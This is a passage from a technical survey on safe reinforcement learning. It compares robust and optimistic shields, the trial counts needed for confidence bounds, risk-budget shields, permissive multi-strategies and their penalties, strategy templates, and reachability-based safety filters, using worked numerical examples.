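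A rule that blocks C is needlessly strict if C causes harm 0.6 percent of the time, but a rule that allows it breaks the limit if the rate is 2 percent. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice for an action with a harm rate between 10 and 30 percent and a limit of 20 percent. A *robust* shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower bound and allows it. The paper also points out that a shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one whose estimate is still too coarse. A robust shield would block an action that nobody had tried, with bounds of 0 and 100 percent, just as it blocks E.

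(These terms concern the model. The optimistic and pessimistic shields of Heck and colleagues in the previous section had an exact model and made assumptions about the agent's behaviour in other branches.)

Research on safe exploration uses similar sets of states. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) describes the states in between as pessimistically unsafe but optimistically safe. It also requires that the agent can reach a state and return from it safely, since a safe state is of little use if leaving it is dangerous. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) has the same requirement and assumes that safety changes only gradually between neighbouring states. Its method can therefore certify unvisited states that are close enough to known safe ones.

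When a task has several steps, "safe under every model" has to mean that a single plan is safe under all of them. Suppose a corridor ends in two doors, one of which leads to a fire, and the agent cannot tell which. No single plan is safe under both possible models, so a robust shield must keep the agent out of the corridor unless it can turn back. Checking each model separately could miss this danger, because each model has a safe door.

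### A best rule for a fixed set of models

If the uncertainty set is fixed and no risk is allowed, there is again a single best rule. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) consider a world in which each action has one definite result, but the supervisor knows only a set of candidate results. They define a *feasible zone* as a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the safety constraint, and every candidate result of every pair is a state for which the zone also contains an action. The agent can therefore continue indefinitely without leaving the zone.

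Any union of feasible zones is also feasible, as with the closed sets of a known model, so the union of all of them is the largest feasible zone. The backward computation also works here if the supervisor always assumes the worst candidate.

Suppose the supervisor in the four-state example doesn't know whether action a in state 2 leads back to state 1 or on to state 3, from which failure is unavoidable. Action b from state 2 certainly leads to state 3. State 2 is now dangerous, so the best worst-case rule blocks b in state 1 and the agent stays there. If an engineer establishes that a leads back to state 1, the original rule applies again and the agent can travel between states 1 and 2. Yang and colleagues point out that, in general, a less uncertain model has a larger feasible zone.

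This rule is the least restrictive of those that are safe under every model in the set. A rule designed for the true model might allow much more, but the supervisor doesn't know which model that is.

A zero-risk rule does not depend on probabilities, so uncertainty about them may be harmless. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows which transitions can occur and that each has a probability above zero. The zero-risk rule is then the same however wide the intervals are, and no action is undecided. The intervals matter only when the designer accepts some risk. In that case the impossibility theorem of the previous section also applies, because a known model is an uncertainty set with one member.

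Treating nature as an opponent can also exaggerate the danger. Most methods assume *rectangularity*, which means that nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. Suppose a drone has a 5 percent chance of crashing on one stretch of its route only in an east wind, and the same chance on another stretch only in a west wind. If the wind keeps one direction all day, the risk is 5 percent. A rectangular model lets the wind change to the worse direction on each stretch, which gives a risk of 9.75 percent. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that rectangularity makes worst-case policies efficient to compute. Without it, the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method for it is known.

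### How large should the set be?

The best worst-case rule depends on the uncertainty set, and data alone do not determine how large that set should be. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (2025) finds the least conservative uncertainty model that explains the observations. This model is a strict lower bound, because the data contradict any less conservative model. The corresponding upper bound is loose.

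In between, the designer has to choose a level of confidence. Suppose testers try an action n times and it never causes harm. If its true harm rate were p, the chance of n clean trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can rule out harm rates above a limit p with 95 percent confidence once this chance is at most 5 percent, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 1 percent, this gives 299 trials. Other limits and levels of confidence require these numbers of clean trials:

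| Limit on harm | 90% confidence | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

An action with 300 clean trials counts as certainly safe for a designer who requires 95 percent confidence, but as undecided for one who requires 99 percent. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra trials. Lowering the limit p on the probability of failure can take many more, because the number of trials needed grows in proportion to 1/p.

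These figures are for actions that never cause harm. If one trial causes harm, the test for a 1 percent limit requires 473 trials instead of 299. An action with a true harm rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without causing harm. If the true rate is 0.8 percent, testers typically need about 7,000 trials to show that it is below the limit, and more than 50 of those trials will cause harm. So a robust rule tends to block actions whose risk is only a little below the limit, even after extensive testing.

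The 95 percent describes how reliable the test is. If testers examined 100 actions that were each slightly too dangerous, about five would pass. A designer who needs all the bounds to hold at once can divide the permitted error among them. Suppose a model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and the designer wants two-sided intervals that are all correct with 95 percent confidence. An action then needs 1,055 clean trials to meet a 1 percent limit, compared with 368 for a single unknown probability. The number of trials per action grows slowly with the number of unknown probabilities, but testers have to repeat the trials for every action in every state.

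The confidence level should also suit the harm limit. If a shield keeps the risk of harm below 1 percent whenever its intervals are correct, and they are correct 95 percent of the time, the overall risk could still be as high as about 6 percent, because the guarantee doesn't apply in the other 5 percent of cases.

The number of trials needed also depends on the statistical method. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which they calculate from the exact distribution of the number of harmful outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula, gives a margin of √(ln(2/τ)/(2n)) around the estimate, where n is the number of trials and τ is the permitted probability of error. If no harmful outcomes occur, lowering the upper bound to 1 percent at 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400 trials with Hoeffding's inequality and 368 with Clopper-Pearson.

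No number of trials can show that an outcome is impossible. A designer who tolerates no risk therefore needs outside knowledge, such as an engineering argument that a valve cannot open by itself. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a common alternative, which is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If this assumption holds with a minimum of 1 percent, 368 trials with the same result are enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that no other result is possible.

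### A robust shield with a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use such intervals to build a shield. They first calculate how safe the agent can be from each state in the worst case. The shield then requires the agent to declare how it will divide its permitted risk among the possible next states.

Let β(s) be an upper bound on the probability of harm from state s if the agent acts as safely as possible and nature chooses the worst probabilities in the uncertainty set. For a bad state, β(s) = 1. For any other state, the *robust Bellman operator* calculates

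minₐ max_μ Σ μ(s′) β(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and μ stands for any probabilities that the uncertainty set permits for action a. The agent chooses the action before nature chooses the probabilities, so the agent gets no credit for having a different safe plan under each model. The algorithm starts from β = 0 in all states except the bad ones and repeats the calculation until the values settle. The shield can also use values that are somewhat too high, provided that another round of the calculation would not raise any of them.

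Suppose an action has three possible next states:

| Next state | β | Bounds on its probability | Nature's worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.75 |
| Risky | 0.1 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bad | 1 | 0–0.05 | 0.05 |

The worst case assigns as much probability as the bounds allow to the bad state, then to the risky state, and the rest to the safe one. The action's risk is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.07. In the best case, it is 0.01. With a limit of 0.05, a robust shield that judged each action separately would block this one, while an optimistic shield would allow it.

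During a run, the shield keeps a *violation budget* y, which is the probability of harm still permitted from the current state onward. It starts at the overall limit p. With each action, the agent declares a new budget v(s′) for every state that could come next. Each new budget must be at least β(s′), so that a safe way to continue exists, and at most 1. The shield also requires the average new budget to be no greater than y, even under the worst probabilities in the set:

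max_μ Σ μ(s′) v(s′) ≤ y.

If the agent randomizes between actions, the limit applies to the average over those actions. Once the next state is known, its declared budget becomes the new y. A bad state always needs a budget of 1. Since the average budget starts at p and never rises, the agent reaches a bad state with probability at most p.

This gets around the impossibility theorem. In the coin example, the agent must declare budgets for H and T before the coin lands, and their average may not exceed the limit of 0.5. It can declare 1 for H and 0 for T to take the harmful action only in H, or the reverse to take it only in T. The reckless policy, which takes the action in both, would need a budget of 1 for each, so the shield rejects it before the toss.

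The theorem applies to shields that use information only from the current run, whereas this shield also uses the agent's declaration of how much risk it reserves for the other branch. The declaration lets the agent make a choice that a saturated shield fixes in advance. Declaring p for H and 1 − p for T has the same effect as choosing one of the infinitely many saturated shields in that example. The drawback is that the agent has to plan its risk, so a designer cannot simply attach this shield to an existing agent that makes no declarations.

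If the supervisor knows only that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the heads policy no longer passes, because its worst-case risk is 0.6. If the agent declares 0 for T, it may declare at most 0.83 for H, which lets it take the harmful action in H 83 percent of the time. If further tosses narrow the range to between 0.49 and 0.51, this rises to 98 percent. Declaring 0.5 for both H and T is allowed in both cases, because the average is 0.5 whatever the probability of heads.

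A limit on the whole policy can also allow actions that the same limit on each action would rule out. In the five-action example, suppose the agent acts once and the overall limit is 1 percent. It could choose C with probability up to 31 percent if it otherwise chose A, because the worst-case average would still be within the limit. It could also choose E, which harms someone at least 30 percent of the time, with probability 1.5 percent. An operator who finds this unacceptable needs a separate limit for each action.

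### What the optimality theorem promises

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe their shield as sound and optimal. Soundness means that every policy the shield allows keeps the probability of harm within the limit under every model in the set. If the true model is in the set, every allowed policy is therefore safe in reality, during and after training.

The optimality theorem concerns expected return, the average total reward that the agent earns. Take any policy that stays within the limit under every model in the set. The theorem promises that the shield allows a policy that earns almost as much, whichever of those models is true. The size of the possible loss depends on how precisely the algorithm has calculated β. Let d be the largest error in β and s₀ the starting state, and define

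ε = d / (d + p − β(s₀)).

If total reward always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε. If the limit is 0.05, the worst-case risk at the start is 0.03 and the error is 0.001, then ε is about 0.048 and the loss is at most 4.8 percent of the range of possible total rewards. If the calculation is exact, there is no loss, and the shield can reproduce the behaviour of every policy that is safe throughout the set.

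The theorem requires rewards to be bounded and the safest plan to be strictly below the limit. If a shield uses a simplified model, each history in that model must also correspond to only one history in the full model. A shield for Pacman may ignore the coins, for instance, because Pacman's path determines which coins remain. In the paper's media streaming test, the shield ignores a data buffer that fills and empties at random, so the condition fails, although the safety guarantee still holds.

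A further theorem compares the shield with the best policy that is safe under the true model, which is the comparison a user would care about. The bound on the loss also depends on how far the learned probabilities may be from the true ones. For tasks without discounting, it replaces ε with ε + ηH/(κ + ηH), where η is the largest possible error in the transition probabilities, H bounds the expected length of a run, and κ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the limit in the worst case. With η = 0.01, H = 100 and κ = 0.05, the added term is 0.95, so the bound is almost uninformative. Reducing the term to 0.05 would require an η of about 0.00003. The theorem shows that the loss disappears as data accumulate, but the bound is unlikely to be useful for a dataset of ordinary size.

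So the shield is "minimally restrictive" in a limited sense. It may block policies that are safe in reality but unsafe under some other model in the set, and the theorem does not limit how often the shield intervenes.

The version that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested is also stricter than the one in the theorem. To simplify learning, it sets the budgets itself by adding the same margin to β for every possible next state. In the coin example, H and T always get 0.5 each. An agent could take the harmful action half the time in each state, but could never save the whole budget for one of them.

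### Comparison with point estimates

A simpler approach is to estimate each probability from the data and treat the estimate as exact. This can go badly wrong when there are few data. An action that causes harm 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of causing none in ten trials, which would make its estimated risk zero. If an agent can choose among 20 such actions, about 12 will look harmless, and a shield that relies on the estimates will allow them.

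Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the two approaches on six tasks: two versions each of media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and built intervals with an overall confidence of 95 percent. They built one robust shield using a known set of possible transitions and another using a set inferred from the data and an assumed minimum probability. They also tested one shield based on point estimates and one based on the true model.

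Both robust shields met the safety requirement whenever the researchers could construct them. The point-estimate shield often failed to meet it with small and moderate samples, even though its agents often earned high rewards, as in Pacman. Agents with robust shields earned less at first, but as the samples grew, their rewards approached those of agents whose shield was built from the true model.

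The measurements alone are weak evidence of safety. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without harm rule out only harm rates above 18 percent at 95 percent confidence. The case for the robust shields rests mainly on the proof. The point-estimate shield's failures are more informative, because they show that the danger arises in ordinary test problems.

With too few samples, a robust shield may not exist at all. For example, in a version of Pacman where the agent sometimes slips and moves in the wrong direction, the intervals were so wide that even the safest plan exceeded the limit in the worst case. Small uncertainties add up quickly over a long task. If 299 clean trials show that each step is at most 1 percent risky, the worst-case risk over 100 steps is 63 percent. To bring it below 5 percent, testers would need about 5,800 clean trials of the action taken at each step.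 The researchers also needed a minimum number of samples before they could build the shield that had to learn which transitions were possible.

When no action meets the risk limit, an operator can collect more data, accept more risk or require less confidence. Brorholt and colleagues instead let the shield continue without its usual guarantee. It then allows the actions whose estimated risk is close to the lowest available.

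Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could take so many samples because they had a simulator. Pacman has 4,624 states even without the coins, so taking 20,000 samples per state requires more than 92 million samples for each action. Few operators could collect that much experience with a physical robot, and collecting it would require trying the dangerous actions.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent cannot collect new data and has to learn from records of an earlier policy. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a robust shield from such records. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible, which states are unsafe and which are goals. They use Hoeffding's inequality to compute an interval for each transition probability from the records, with an overall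 confidence of 90 percent in their experiments.

For each action, the shield calculates the worst-case probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state before reaching a goal, or never reach a goal, even if it acts as safely as possible afterwards. It allows the action if this probability is below a limit θ. With the stated confidence, every allowed action also meets this limit under the true model. But like the per-action shields in the previous section, this one does not account for past risk, so the risk of a whole run can exceed θ.

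Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with *safe policy improvement*, a family of methods that seek a policy likely to do at least about as well as the old one. One such method copies the old policy wherever an action appears too rarely in the records. "Safe" here refers to performance, so if the old policy was dangerous, the method may copy its dangerous actions. The shield removes the blocked actions from the old policy and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. The learning algorithm then improves the policy using only allowed actions.

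They tested two of these methods, with and without a shield, on four problems that ranged from a river with 26 states to a Pacman maze with about 118,000. Each experiment had 1,000 runs. With small datasets, the shielded methods generally earned more on average, and the gain was larger in the worst 1 percent of runs. In Pacman, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded versions usually performed about equally well.

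These results measure safety indirectly, through the penalties the agent receives in unsafe states. It is also unclear how often the formal guarantee applied. When no action in a state met the limit, the shield allowed the actions that came closest to meeting it, as in the work of Brorholt and colleagues. The limit for Pacman was 1 percent. Where an action could lead to harm in the next step, Hoeffding intervals need tens of thousands of observations of that action in that state to establish a risk that low. Much of the improvement in Pacman may therefore have come from the fallback, which steers the agent toward the least dangerous actions without certifying that they meet the limit.

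With a fixed dataset, undecided actions also stay undecided. If the old policy never tried an action in some state, its probability interval stays at almost 0 to 1, and the shield blocks the action unless all its possible outcomes are safe. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, shielded agents with little data learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal.

When the limit stayed the same, the old policy with the shield applied sometimes performed worse with more data. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen limits that worked well for small datasets, where the wide intervals added a margin of safety. More data narrowed the intervals and shrank that margin, so more actions passed the test and the policy could take risks closer to the stated limit, which the shield had previously blocked.

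## Can a score of permissiveness pick one rule?

When no safe rule allows everything that any safe rule would allow, a designer can still score each safe rule by how much permissiveness it loses and choose the one that loses the least. Such a score can rank two rules even when each allows something the other blocks. However, sometimes no rule has the best score and sometimes many rules tie for it, and the result depends heavily on what the score measures.

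### Multi-strategies and penalties

*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) develops this idea for systems that involve both chance and an uncooperative environment. An ordinary strategy picks one action in each state, whereas a *multi-strategy* allows a set of actions and lets the agent choose among them. A multi-strategy is *sound* if the agent meets the requirement whichever allowed actions it picks and whatever the environment does. The requirement can limit the probability of reaching certain states, or the average total of a quantity such as time or energy.

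The designer sets a *penalty* for blocking each action in each state. A multi-strategy's *static* score is the sum of the penalties for all the actions it blocks, across all states. Its *dynamic* score is the worst-case average total over a run, counting an action's penalty each time the agent enters a state where that action is blocked. A sound multi-strategy with the lowest possible score is *optimally permissive*.

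In their running example, a robot moves between four locations and must reach the last one in at most five moves on average. A second robot sometimes gets in its way when it moves east. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, while going east and then south takes 5, so a multi-strategy can allow both routes. It has to block only one action, a move north partway along the first route. If every action has a penalty of 1, the static score is 1. If the limit were 16 moves, the multi-strategy could allow that action too, and its score would be 0.

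The same method can also give useful answers to larger problems. In a model of a futures market, Dräger and colleagues required that the investor be guaranteed 90 percent of the highest expected profit. The best multi-strategy, with a penalty of 1, made the investor buy shares at once but allowed any action after that. In a model of a local electricity network, they limited the probability that a user would break the rules for sharing power at busy times. Lowering the limit from 10 percent to 1 percent raised the penalty from 52 to 186.

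The largest model had 96,666 states. With the faster of two solvers, finding the best multi-strategy took between half a second and three and a half minutes, compared with less than six seconds for a single strategy. The solver finds better multi-strategies as it runs, and all of them are sound, so an operator can stop it early and still have a safe multi-strategy, though a less permissive one.

### Lotteries and missing optima

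A multi-strategy can also be *randomised*, drawing the set of allowed actions at random each time. Suppose an agent acts once, choosing between a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm, and the probability of harm must not exceed 0.5. A deterministic multi-strategy has to block the harmful action, for a penalty of 1. A randomised one can block it with probability 0.5, so the probability of harm is at most 0.5 and the average penalty is 0.5. Dräger and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that randomised multi-strategies can score better than deterministic ones.

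A better score probably doesn't always mean a better rule here. With a limit of 1 percent, the best randomised rule would, one time in 100, let the agent take an action that is certain to cause harm. An operator who objects to this could consider only deterministic rules.

There may also be no optimal randomised rule. Suppose an agent can wait or go, and the requirement is that it eventually goes. A rule that blocks waiting with probability ε is sound for any ε above zero, because the agent will sooner or later have to go. If ε is zero, the rule is not sound, since the agent could wait forever. The rule's static penalty is ε, so every sound rule can be improved by making ε smaller, for example by reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01.

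The dynamic score is the same for all these rules. If the agent waits whenever it can, it visits the state 1/ε times on average before it has to go. Each visit adds a penalty of ε, so the average total is 1 whatever the value of ε.

There are only finitely many deterministic multi-strategies, so an optimal one always exists. The backward computation is fast when no risk is allowed, but Dräger and colleagues prove that finding the best-scoring rule is NP-hard, whether the rules are deterministic or randomised and whether the penalties are static or dynamic. Their proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

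A risk limit creates the same difficulty. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and three separate branches each offer one risky action. Allowing these actions adds 6, 5 and 5 percentage points of risk, and blocking them incurs penalties of 7, 5 and 5. A rule that allows the first action, which has the highest penalty, cannot allow either of the others without exceeding the limit, so it incurs a penalty of 10. The best rule blocks the first and allows the other two, for a penalty of 7. In general, the designer has to compare combinations of actions, and each additional action doubles the number of combinations.

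### Scoring rules when the model is uncertain

Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, apply the idea to interval MDPs. They look for the multi-strategy that allows the most actions, counted over all states, while meeting the requirement under every model in the uncertainty set. They formulate this search as a *mixed-integer linear programme*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

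The programme has two main kinds of variable. The variable y(s, a) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows action a in state s, and 0 if it blocks it. The variable x(s) is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal from state s. The solver maximises the sum of all the y(s, a), subject to four constraints:

- At least one action must be allowed in each state, so the sum of y(s, a) over the actions in s is at least 1.
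- From the starting state, the guarantee must meet the required probability p, so x(s₀) ≥ p.
- At a goal state, x(s) = 1.
- For every action a in every other state s, and for every extreme choice v of the transition probabilities,

x(s) ≤ Σ Pᵥ(s, a, s′) x(s′) + M(1 − y(s, a)).

The last constraint makes the guarantee robust by requiring that x(s) not exceed the average guarantee after the action, even under the worst probabilities. The average changes linearly with the probabilities, so a worst case always lies at a corner of the permitted range, and only the corners need checking. If the rule blocks the action, y(s, a) = 0 and the large constant M makes the right-hand side so large that the constraint has no effect. When the requirement is a limit on harm, x(s) is instead an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state, and the inequalities are reversed.

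In Huynh and colleagues' navigation example, a robot can try to reach its goal with one *fast* move or two *medium* moves. The fast move succeeds with probability 0.78 ± ε. If failure is permanent, the constraints reduce to x(s₀) ≤ 0.78 − ε, so the robot's guaranteed success rate is 0.68 when ε = 0.1. In the table below, each medium move succeeds with probability 0.89 ± ε. This figure is illustrative, but it gives the same sets of allowed actions that they report.

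| Required success rate | ε | Worst case, fast | Worst case, medium | Allowed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.71 | fast and medium |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.62 | fast |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.62 | fast and medium |

Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.10 removes the medium action, and so does raising the required rate from 0.60 to 0.65. The medium route would be slightly better if the model were exact, at 0.89² = 0.79, but it loses more as the intervals widen because the robot is exposed to the uncertainty twice.

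An action with many possible next states can have very many extreme choices, so Huynh and colleagues give a second version of the programme that uses extra variables to bound the worst case without listing those choices. Both versions find the same optimum. The team tested both on a laptop, and the table shows the largest model in each of four domains. The shares count only states where the agent has a choice.

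| Task | States | Actions kept by a single policy | Actions kept by the multi-strategy | Time, listing corners | Time, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 640 | 26.2% | 99.3% | 145 s | 4.3 s |
| Semi-autonomous driving | 567 | 33.3% | 97.5% | 2,565 s | 4,030 s |
| Obstacle navigation | 113,036 | 24.1% | 74.1% | 3.2 s | 14.8 s |
| Warehouse navigation | 11,012 | 50.0% | 99.98% | 0.7 s | 3.0 s |

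The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. The published figures imply that only 28 of the 113,036 states in the obstacle model offer a choice. In the driving model, increasing the states from 279 to 567 raised the time for the first version from 0.6 seconds to 43 minutes.

The multi-strategies leave the agent more choice than a single policy does, but the percentages are a poor measure of how much the blocked actions matter. In the smallest warehouse model, the multi-strategy blocks one of about 2,000 actions, which could be a pointless detour or the only way into half the building.

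### Goals that must eventually be reached

Requirements to reach a goal cause a further problem, because an agent can postpone the goal forever. If waiting leads back to the same state, the last constraint of the programme becomes x(s) ≤ x(s). Any value satisfies this, so the solver could certify that a robot is sure to arrive even if it waits forever. Huynh and colleagues assume that such loops have already been removed from the model. Dräger and colleagues add constraints that give each state a rank. Wherever the multi-strategy guarantees some reward, every allowed action must either yield a reward immediately or be able to lead to a state with a lower rank.

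Both solutions are stricter than the goal requires. A deterministic multi-strategy allows the same actions on every visit to a state, so it has to forbid waiting altogether rather than let the agent wait three times and then make it go.

The strategy templates of Anand and colleagues avoid this by adding conditions about the long run to the list of forbidden moves. A template can contain three kinds of condition:

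- The agent may never make an *unsafe* move.
- It may make a *co-live* move only a finite number of times.
- If it keeps returning to the states where the moves in a *live group* begin, it must also keep making at least one of those moves.

In the four-state example, suppose the agent has to visit state 2 again and again. Action b in state 2 is still unsafe, and action b in state 1 forms a live group by itself. The agent can wait in state 1 as long as it likes before each trip to state 2, provided it always goes eventually. If the agent must instead eventually stay in state 1 forever, action b there is co-live, and the agent can make any finite number of trips first.

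Computing a template has the same worst-case running time as finding one strategy, and the agent can often adapt without a new computation. For example, if one move in a live group becomes unavailable, the agent can use another. Anand and colleagues tested their method on 1,400 benchmark problems, many of which combined several goals. Templates for different goals can conflict, for instance when one requires a move that another allows only finitely often. The program then has to recompute them. The method may miss solutions in principle, but in every test it found all the states from which the agent could succeed.

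Templates for such goals are not maximally permissive. Suppose an agent must keep returning to a depot. It can go there directly or through a junction, where the environment sends it either on to the depot or back to where it came from. The template requires the agent to keep using the direct route. The agent could instead try the junction first each time and go directly only if the environment sends it back. This strategy always succeeds, but the template excludes it because the agent might never take the direct route.

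Agents that choose at random need an extra condition. *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) lets an agent make a co-live move but lowers the move's probability after each use. This is not enough by itself, because if the probability stays at one in a million until the next use, an agent that returns to the state forever will eventually make the move again, and the same is true after every later reduction. (The procedure can also raise the probabilities of competing moves, which may solve the problem.) *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) gives a sufficient condition by requiring the move's probabilities over all visits to have a finite sum. The sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfies this condition, while 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on does not.

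Templates also assume that the agent must succeed with certainty or with probability 1. If it must succeed only 75 percent of the time, the choices it may make in one state depend on the risks it takes in others. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) handles this by combining a template with a *certificate*, which assigns each state an upper bound on the probability of failure. The agent may make any choice that does not raise this bound on average.

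In their example, a robot starts at location 1 or 2 with equal probability and has to reach a factory. From either location it can take a safe path or a risky one, on which it gets stuck half the time. If the certificate assigns 0.25 to each location, the robot may take the risky path with probability up to 0.5 from either one. Another valid certificate assigns 0.5 to location 1 and 0 to location 2, so the robot may always take the risky path from location 1 but never from location 2. A certificate therefore fixes in advance how the agent divides its risk among the branches.

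### One set of rules, four scores

Counting allowed actions is one way to measure how restrictive a rule is. A designer could also measure how often the rule intervenes, how far it changes the agent's proposed action, or how much value the agent loses.

Suppose an automatic saw has 20 speed settings. Nine jobs in ten are timber, which it cuts at speed 15, and the tenth is glass, which it cuts at speed 5. Three possible rules are all safe. Rule A blocks speed 15 and substitutes 14. Rule B blocks speeds 16 to 20, which the saw never uses. Rule C blocks speed 5 and substitutes 6, which cracks the glass.

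| Measure | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings allowed | 19 | 15 | 19 |
| Interventions per 100 jobs | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Average change in speed setting | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Output lost | 6% | 0 | 10% |

Rule B allows the fewest settings but is the least restrictive by every other measure. Rules A and C allow the same number of settings. Rule C intervenes less often than Rule A and changes the speed less on average, but it loses more output because a small change ruins the glass, while timber only takes a little longer to cut.

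One advantage of counting allowed actions is that a designer can do it without knowing the agent. If a customer later orders a material that needs speed 18, Rule B will matter. But the count also depends on how the engineer lists the actions. If each setting above 15 were divided into ten finer ones, Rule B would block 50 settings instead of 5, although the saw would work exactly as before. The count can also include actions the agent will never be able to take. In the navigation example, blocking the first medium move prevents the robot from reaching the place where it would make the second, but the score still includes the second move.

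How often a rule intervenes measures its burden on a particular agent. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the *intervention rate* as the share of proposed actions that fall outside the allowed set, with each state weighted by how often the shielded agent visits it. The same rule can therefore have very different rates for different agents. Rule A intervenes in 90 of every 100 jobs here, but it would never intervene with a saw that cut only glass.

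A rule with a low intervention rate can also be severely restrictive. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield built from an agent's own behaviour, which allows only what that agent would do anyway. It never interferes with that agent, but it could block almost everything another agent tried. Weighting by visits has a similar effect. If a rule keeps an agent out of a large region by refusing one early action, only that refusal counts towards the rate, however much the agent would have done in the region.

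The size of the correction is mainly useful for continuous controls such as steering, where a slight adjustment usually matters less than a sharp one, though Rule C is an exception. Lost value is closest to what an operator cares about, but someone has to define value first. If the reward for the saw measured only timber, Rule C would appear to lose no value.

Researchers can also report several measures without combining them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports the share of overreaching actions that a system blocked and the share of required actions that it carried out. It keeps these figures separate because a system could block more overreach by blocking more of everything. It also reports how many permission prompts users received and how much time they spent on them. Separate measures show the trade-offs, but they don't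 identify a best rule when one system does better on one measure and worse on another.

### Ties and weights

Even a single score may leave several rules tied. Huynh and colleagues note that several multi-strategies can allow the same maximum number of actions. In the coin example, a rule that allows the harmful action only in H and a rule that allows it only in T each block one action, for a total penalty of 1. Randomised rules that divide the allowance between the two branches have the same total penalty, so infinitely many saturated shields tie for the best score.

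The two certificates for the factory robot also tie. Baier and colleagues start each state's score at 1, which means the agent may choose any action there, and subtract the amount by which the worst action would raise the certificate's number. The even certificate scores 0.75 at each location, and the uneven one scores 1 at location 1 and 0.5 at location 2, so both total 1.5.

Weights can break a tie. Huynh and colleagues let a designer give each action its own weight in the total, and the penalties of Dräger and colleagues do the same. But a small difference in weight can have a large effect. If the penalty for blocking the harmful action is 1.01 in H and 1 in T, the best rule gives the entire risk allowance to H, because each unit of risk improves the score slightly more there.

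Weights can also reverse a ranking. If the saw's owner weights each setting by how often the saw uses it, Rule A loses 0.9 and Rule B loses nothing, so the weighted count now ranks the rules in the same order as the frequency of intervention. Dräger and colleagues recommend choosing penalties that reflect the relative importance of the actions, and they point out that the resulting totals may be meaningful only relative to each other.

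Weighting works best when the designer knows what the freedom is for. In one case study, Dräger and colleagues considered an Android app that collected stock prices from several data sources, any of which might fail. They set higher penalties for blocking the two most efficient sources at each moment, and the resulting multi-strategy always left the app at least two sources to choose from. For the saw, weights based on past use protect the timber jobs, but a customer who orders only glass would have reason to prefer different weights.

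## How do safety filters decide when to override, and what if the override is unsafe too?

A car's steering angle and braking force can take any value in a range, so a designer cannot count the actions that a rule allows. The designer can instead measure restrictiveness by how often the filter intervenes or how much it changes the proposed control. The two most common safety filter designs correspond to these measures. Both need a safe control to be available when the proposed one is dangerous.

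### Waiting until the last safe moment

Suppose a car is driving toward a wall and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. At speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. If d is the distance to the wall, then

V = d − v²/10

is the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. While V is positive, the car can still stop in time. When V is zero it has to brake at once, and when V is negative it will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

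V is the *reachability value function* of this system. In general, this function gives the closest the system will come to failure if the controller acts optimally from now on and disturbances such as wind are as harmful as possible. The states where V is zero or less form the *backward reachable tube*, the continuous counterpart of the dangerous states that the backward computation finds in a small MDP.

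*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) describes the switching filter based on this function. The filter passes the proposed control while V is positive and applies the safest control when V reaches zero. If V is exact and the filter can react instantly, no safe filter can intervene later.

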